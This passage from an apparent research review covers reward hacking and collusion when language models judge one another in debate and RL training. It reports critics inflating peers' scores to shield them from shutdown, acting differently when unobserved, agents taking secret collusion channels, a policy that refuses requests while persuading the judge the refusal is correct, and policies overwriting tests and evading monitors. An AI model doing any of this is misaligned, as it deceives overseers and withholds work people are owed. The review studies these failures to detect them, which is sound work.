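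The sum of the rewards offers little protection against collusion if both models already pursue a common goal and will accept a lower reward to achieve it.

### Local incentives against collusion

In their post about the DeepMind experiments, Kenton and colleagues concede that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try their hardest to win. Models that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. But Kenton and colleagues argue that debate training is safer than relying on debate between such models after deployment, because training starts with models that do not yet collude and "locally precludes collusion".

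The argument is local and concerns only small changes in behaviour. Under the branching method described earlier, the critic writes several critiques of the same solution. Suppose most report a real error and earn 0.6, while one ignores the error and earns 0.1. Training then makes ignoring errors less likely. But if every critique ignores the error, they all earn 0.1 and the algorithm has nothing better to reinforce. Training should therefore be better at preventing collusion than at removing it once it is established.

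The earlier experiment in which both players were told to mislead the weakened judge gives this argument some support. Early in training, the critic often missed blatant errors or accepted openly flawed mathematics, which is roughly how a colluding pair would behave. By the end, the reward had made the two players opponents again, although they had been following a prompt rather than a goal acquired in training.

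No published debate training run appears to have shown collusion between the generator and the critic. In the known failures, critics attack correct answers instead. But Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Guan and Hou describe no test designed to detect collusion. A critic that deliberately overlooked a few errors would look much like one that had failed to find them.

Wells and colleagues assume that the judge is not adversarial and that developers take care to align it, for example by fine-tuning it on human verdicts. DeepMind froze its judge and gave it no reward, so the judge could not learn to favour any agent. It could still have started with a bias toward text from a related model.

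### Judges that prefer their own answers

Several studies have found that LLM judges prefer their own answers, even when another model's answer is better. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five models on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Each model judged its own answer and explanation against another model's. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answers in 73% of comparisons but had the better answer in only 66%.

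Judges seemed to prefer their own wrong answers partly because they recognised them. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to prefer that answer correlated with its tendency to identify it as its own (0.63). Mahbub and Feng therefore had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, which made judges less likely to recognise their wrong answers and to choose them. The same edits had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, so a loss of quality does not explain the change.

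Removing more of the stylistic differences increased self-preference instead. This happened when the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. With no difference in style left, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Rewording can't remove that kind of preference without also changing what the answer claims.

Much of the measured bias may not be self-preference at all. A judge that answers a question wrongly may find the question hard, and may therefore choose badly between any two answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer to the same question:

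self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer.

Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time on the reading-comprehension questions, but it also chose other models' wrong answers 28.8% of the time. Only the difference of 6.5 percentage points is evidence of self-preference.

| Judge | Test | Chose its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
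|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, including Mahbub and Feng's, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, though, and on general instructions it grew with the size of the Qwen judge, from about zero for the three smallest models to 11.9 points for the largest.

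Self-preference may also matter less in training than in a contest between models. In single-player training, one policy writes all the answers in a group. If the judge adds 0.1 to every answer's score because of the policy's style, subtracting the group's average removes the bonus. The bias distorts training only when it favours some of the policy's answers over others, for example because they contain a mistake that the judge also makes.

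### Training the judge and the policy together

Favouritism becomes more dangerous when one model both writes and grades the answers, and training changes its weights in both roles. The model can then raise its reward by grading more leniently as well as by changing its answers, whereas a policy with a separate judge can only change its answers. A single training objective does not distinguish between the two. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the result "always-yes collapse". The model also tends to be overconfident about the answers it finds easiest to write.

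An answer key does not necessarily solve this problem. *V1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to score them from 0 to 1, with tests that establish which programs are correct. It warns of two ways in which this can go wrong:

- The model may score every program 0.5, which is never far wrong. *V1* prevents this by rewarding a score only if it is within 0.2 of the truth.
- The model may write empty programs because it can easily recognise them as wrong and earn the grader's reward. The risk arises when it practises grading on pairs of wrong programs, so leaving out those pairs should remove it.

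Drift can also occur when the judge is a separate model that isn't rewarded for leniency. In iterative RLHF, developers periodically retrain the reward model on people's comparisons of the current policy's answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this retraining can reinforce the errors that the policy has learned to exploit, although it is meant to correct them. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so the policy influences the reward model that will later score it. Ordinary training doesn't account for this influence and only maximizes the current reward model's score.

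They add a correction to the reward. In its simplest form, the correction is proportional to

−(r − U) × s,

where r is the reward model's score for an answer, U is the answer's true quality, and s measures how strongly training on that answer would change the score. If r is 8, U is 5 and s is 0.1, the correction is −0.3. An answer that the reward model underrates gets a bonus instead.

Developers do not know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that compares successive reward models. If retraining lowers an answer's score from 8 to 7, the drop suggests that the earlier model overrated it, and this version penalises the policy for similar answers.

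In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training approached the best solution and then moved away from it. Training with the correction reached the best solution when it used the true values of U. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often helped even without the correction.

The language-model evidence is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, using a frozen model of the same size in place of human raters. They compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The correction based on the raters' true preferences won 440 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 256. The version that developers could use in practice won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties. These results show that the correction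 improved the answers, but we can't tell from a final win rate whether ordinary training had collapsed or just improved less.

### How fast should the judge change?

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) studied the same feedback loop in a setting small enough to measure completely. The policy wrote sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there were only 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The judge started with a rough estimate of that quality and then trained on the policy's outputs. In the basic version, true quality stopped improving after the first round, while the judge's scores kept rising.

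| How the judge changed | True quality at the end | Correlation between the judge's scores and true quality |
|---|---|---|
| After every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never (frozen) | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Several judges averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Periodic reset to its starting state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| After every tenth policy update | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| After every tenth update, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
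| Continual correction with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge stopped it from drifting but hardly improved the outputs. Updating it slowly worked better, and a few true labels helped a little more. Sarr tried several settings for most remedies and reported only the best, which may make them look more effective than they are. The experiment also involved no language. Still, it shows that a judge can drift without any intention to collude.

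Some evidence also favours training the judge and the policy together. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that a judge has to keep learning because a better policy writes answers that are closer in quality and therefore harder to rank. In *EvoLM*, alternating updates to the policy and the model that writes its grading criteria worked better than training the criteria first and then freezing them.

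What the judge learns from may explain the conflict. *EvoLM*'s criteria writer trained on pairs in which one answer was presumed better, so criteria that approved everything would have failed. A judge that learns only from its own approval has no such check. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that rewards a model generates entirely for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge without human preferences.

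### Agents with a private channel

Training can directly reward agents for being lenient with each other and a judge for drifting toward approval. A constant-sum debate, however, does not reward the players for secretly coordinating or protecting another model. The evidence on those two behaviors comes from tests that did not update the agents' weights, so it shows tendencies models may have before this training, not whether the training teaches them.

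*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on cooperative tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. In some runs, two of the agents could also exchange private messages. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's.

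With ordinary instructions, adding the private channel increased the pair's advantage for 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, because about half would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 of the 19.

The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Under ordinary instructions, an LLM judge reading the messages detected a clear increase in collusion for only two models. Some agents also planned to collude but did not act on the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Most teams were copies of one model, and the private channel gave the pair both secrecy and more room to communicate, so the experiment cannot fully separate these effects.

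*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would accept an unfair advantage when they were free to refuse. In a bluffing game and a competition for shared resources, the models were offered a private channel or secret strategic hints, both described as unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time.

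Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the offer when it mentioned unfairness. When it didn't, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. Refusing an offer labelled as unfair is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse the same advantage without that label.

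Acceptance did not always lead to an alliance, because the chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the channel.

A more direct concern for debate is that a critic may protect the model it grades. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the scores of underperforming peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Debate training normally involves no threat of shutdown,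 but these models did abandon a grading role for a goal that nobody had assigned.

The concern extends beyond purpose-built tests. Nakamura and colleagues cite the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as an example of agents that coordinate through message boards and may collude. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incident.

### Defences

A judge from a different model family never grades its own text, which reduces self-preference but doesn't remove errors that many models accept. When Zhou trained Gemma on its own judgments, a Qwen judge that played no part in the training was also fooled more often. In two runs that went wrong, it accepted 62% and 64% of wrong answers, up from 35%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds the same pattern with separate, frozen judges.

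A frozen judge cannot learn to collude with the policy, but its initial quality matters more. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a frozen judge's average reward never exceeded the true accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy during training. The judge's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a simpler judge built on the same model. However, the judge scored only 25,600 answers in each run, and a longer run would give the policy more time to find a weakness. If the judge needs updating, Sarr's results favour infrequent updates and some trusted labels.

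Debaters need only the question and each other's visible turns. A developer can therefore block shared files, memory and private messages, and record everything the debaters send each other. Where agents must communicate more freely, Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing private messages and checking agents' claims against independent information both reduced collusion.

Swapping partners can expose a critic that is more lenient toward the model it trained with. A developer could train two solver-critic pairs separately, then have each critic examine the other pair's solutions. If a critic reports 70% of the errors in the other solver's solutions but only 40% of those in its partner's, it may be lenient toward its partner, or its partner may just make subtler errors. Planting the same errors in both sets of solutions would make the test fairer. Kenton and colleagues' cross-play did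 not test for this leniency, because it matched players from nearby stages of a single run, which would probably share it.

Audits should examine actions as well as messages. In a debate, that means checking whether the critic reports a known error and how the judge rules on it, even if the exchange sounds adversarial. The players should not be able to tell they are being audited. Fortune reports that some critics inflated their peers' scores when they thought nobody was watching, but graded accurately when they thought people were.

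## Checking the reward when there is no answer key

Most experiments so far used questions with known answers, so the researchers could see when the reward stopped tracking accuracy. Essays, research plans and career advice have no answer key. A developer who trains on such tasks sees the reward rise whether or not the answers improve, and has to look for indirect evidence that the judge still works.

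### A stronger judge kept out of training

The obvious check is to have a stronger judge grade some of the policy's answers during training, without using its scores as the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest this for future debate experiments on tasks without clear answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade answers to unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps, and a widening gap between their scores counts as a sign of reward hacking.

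This works only while the policy's tricks don't fool the stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, March 2026) reports a case in which the tricks fooled both judges. This group, which is not the one that tested two-judge panels, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. That model scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave only a score, while others had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

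The researchers then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. With the non-reasoning judges, the check worked. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9, while the reference judge's rose, peaked and fell. Using larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the fall, and neither did giving the judge criteria written by the reference judge.

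Both sets of scores rose with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reference judge's scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained this way and found the same deception throughout. The policy declined the request and added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was correct. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target this pattern did not help.

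The policy also scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored even higher using similar tricks.

| Model | Win rate, creative writing | Win rate, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
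| Llama 8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The training judge may have picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by learning from its reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without showing it that reasoning. It agreed with the reference judge almost as well as the first judge did (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against it fooled that judge and not the reference judge. A held-out judge is therefore a poor check on a training judge that learned from it. An unrelated judge should be a better check, but it can still be fooled. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training and still preferred the deceptive answers.

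If a stronger judge's score falls while the reward rises, the developer has good reason to suspect reward hacking. If both rise, the answers may have improved, or the policy may have learned a trick that works on both judges, so the stronger judge's score can't replace an answer key. The judges in this study are old, and newer ones may reject this deception, but a policy trained for long enough may learn another.

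### Asking the held-out judge a different question

Sometimes the judge applies its criteria correctly but the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in a medical run with a strong training judge. Three held-out judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the grading criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

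On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the weight in the training criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. A developer should therefore also have the held-out judge pick the better answer overall, without showing it the training criteria.

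### Evidence from creative writing

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested AI rewards on a subjective task and had people judge the results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Chinese greetings, such as New Year wishes, and compared two sources of reward.

The first was a reward model that learned from a multi-agent evaluation. One agent retrieved popular greetings for comparison, two argued for and against the new greeting, a fourth weighed their arguments, and a fifth reviewed the verdict. The second was an LLM judge that scored each greeting 0 or 1. The researchers had another model write bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and revised the judge's instructions when it made mistakes. They also corrected the judge using labelled greetings.

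Twenty-two trained raters, all company employees or interns, scored the greetings for language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. They worked separately from the research team, but Wei and colleagues do not say whether the raters knew which model had written each greeting. The table shows the share of greetings that met the raters' standard.

| Training | Festival greetings | Ordinary greetings |
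|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitating examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Imitating examples, then the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Imitating examples, then the adversarially trained judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| The adversarially trained judge alone | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Wei and colleagues favour the adversarially trained judge, which had the best results and didn't need the imitation stage. Training with the reward model alone did not converge, but when both methods started from the same imitation-trained policy, the reward model did slightly better. Both methods improved on imitation alone, but the differences between them are too small to rank the two rewards. Greetings are also short enough for a person to judge at a glance, so they are much easier to check than a research plan.

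The researchers also tested the multi-agent evaluation on 2,000 greetings, half of which were popular with users. It classified 87.6% correctly. Without the agent that argued against each greeting, it approved nearly everything. Without the agent that argued in favour, it recognised only 7.4% of the popular greetings. In debate training, a judge that reads only a critic's objections might likewise reject almost any creative writing, since a critic can always find something to dislike. A rebuttal may therefore matter more for creative writing than it did for mathematics.

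These agents argued only to produce preference data and were not trained with a reward for winning. No 2026 study appears to have trained a generator and a critic through debate on a subjective task. The debate training runs described earlier all used questions with known answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also describes training a model for debate, but its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

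### Mixing in questions with known answers

A developer can add some checkable questions to the training set, let the judge score them like the rest, and use the answer key only to measure the judge's accuracy. This applies Zhou's hidden-anchor audit to a small part of the training data. The audit should count both the wrong answers that the judge accepts and the correct answers that it rejects, because a generator can cause the first kind of error and a critic can cause the second. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines both kinds in one number.

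The checkable questions need to be hard, because Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. An audit of easy questions could find no exploitation even if the policy was exploiting the reward on hard ones.

Each check also has to include enough wrong answers to show whether the judge is accepting more of them. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers at first and 20% later. With 200 wrong answers at each check, the increase is almost three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With 50, it is only 1.4 standard errors.

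This check reveals tricks that work on many kinds of questions, such as a phrase that wins the judge's approval on any question. It would miss a policy that answers mathematics questions honestly but flatters the judge in essays. Checkable questions should therefore resemble the real task as closely as possible. For summaries, a developer could write source texts with a few facts that any good summary must report correctly.

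*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. This shows whether the policy will exploit a loophole it finds, but not whether it has found others that nobody planted.

### Reading answers blind

In Liu and colleagues' study, the reference judge missed the deception, and people later found it by reading answers. Reading a random sample of 100 answers is enough to find a common trick but not a rare one.

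| Share of answers that use the trick | Chance that 100 answers include at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

Readers should compare an earlier and a later checkpoint's answers to the same prompts, shown in random order, without knowing which answer is newer or how the judge scored them. Otherwise they may assume the newer or higher-scoring answer is better. They should also read many answers together, because a habit that looks harmless in one answer may be a problem if it recurs.

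OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often, but no evaluation score or training metric clearly showed a problem. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

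A language model can do some of the work of comparing early and late answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers planted biases in a judge so they would know roughly when hacking began. An agent that compared early and late answers located the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. In the medical runs, a habit of wishing the patient well took hold by step 68, while open self-praise took until step 460, so someone checking only for obvious tricks could miss the earlier hacking.

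A benchmark graded by an LLM cannot replace this reading. A policy that had learned to praise its own answers scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for a policy trained without the planted bias. But the self-praising policy scored lower, 23.7 compared with 33.3, on an instruction-following test that a program can check.

Debate was meant to expose flaws that even careful readers miss. They can notice repetition, evasion and flattery in a long research plan, but may not notice that its central experiment cannot work.

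### Warning signs in the training records

In the DeepMind baseline runs, the judge's explanations became much shorter as the policy learned to fool it. A developer can track their length with very little effort, but no study appears to have tested whether it is a reliable warning sign. Explanations could also get shorter because the answers have become clearer and easier to check. If explanations get shorter while the reward rises, that is a reason to read some answers, but not enough to stop a run.

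A sudden jump in the held-out judge's score may also be a sign of gaming, since Liu and colleagues' policies improved fastest once they had apparently found the deception. Another sign is text that seems addressed to the grader, such as self-assessments or claims that the answer has passed its tests.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a more informative signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the grading criteria in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the criteria:

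gap = average log-probability per token without the criteria − average log-probability per token with them.

If these averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the held-out judges' score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it wasn't useful for deciding when to stop training.

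The gap cannot show whether the criteria themselves are bad. The gap kept closing until the end of the medical run with the strong training judge, even though the held-out judges preferred the original model when they judged without the criteria.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a signal that can appear before reward hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of answers, those with a high score on the study's probe went on to hack in 37% of answers 20 steps later. But building the probe requires answers that pass the training reward and fail a true check, so a developer still needs some known answers.

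### Acting on a detector's score

A developer could also use a detector to lower the reward for suspicious answers or leave them out of training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried both with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The model could cheat by overwriting the tests in a coding task, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis in a medical chat, or inventing facts in a biography. The detector was either an LLM judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the Qwen model's activations.

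Simple penalties failed in most of the coding runs because the policy learned to evade the detector. For example, when the detector was an LLM judge, the share of cheating answers that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors leave the policy no pattern to exploit.

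Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also led to more evasion of the detector. When the penalty grew with the detector's score and had double weight, 40% of runs ended with almost all answers wrong. Dropping flagged answers stopped the policy from changing its activations to evade the probe, though the policy still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. With an LLM judge as the detector, dropping flagged answers worked no better than penalising them.

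Wong and colleagues then used a more sensitive threshold and easier training questions. They tried this with either a stronger judge or a probe, dropping the answers the probe flagged. In the medical chat, both versions reduced cheating to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge fully suppressed cheating, but the probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The researchers knew each loophole in advance, but a developer working on a new subjective task would not.

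A detector that affects training also stops being an independent check. In three of the coding runs, the judge used as the detector lost 43% of its accuracy at detecting cheating. Three judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34%, so the evasion also worked on them. A developer who uses a detector in training still needs human readers or known answers to find out whether it works.

### When to stop

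A developer should choose the stopping rule before training, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. The rule below assumes regular checks and saved checkpoints. Pause the run if any of these happens:

1. On the hard checkable questions, the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, or correct but rejected, rises at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two checks in a row.
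2. The held-out judge's score falls at two checks in a row while the reward rises, or the judge prefers the starting model when it judges without the training criteria.
3. Blind readers prefer the earlier checkpoint in at least 60 of 100 pairs, or find the same trick in several answers.

Shorter explanations, a sudden jump in score or a gap that stops closing should prompt an extra round of reading. Any one of these signs is enough reason to pause, even if the other checks look good, because Liu and colleagues' reference judge gave its highest scores to deceptive answers.

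Waiting for two alarms in a row prevents many false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64%, but the chance of two in a row is less than 5%. If readers have no preference, they will choose the earlier checkpoint in 60 or more of 100 pairs about 3% of the time. Lyu and colleagues used a similar 5-point threshold to mark the start of exploitation. The other thresholds are untested starting points.

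After an alarm, the developer should go back to the last checkpoint before the first bad result, have people read its answers, and fix the judge or the criteria before resuming. If there is no alarm, the developer should end the run once readers show no preference for the newer checkpoint in two consecutive rounds, even if the reward is still rising.
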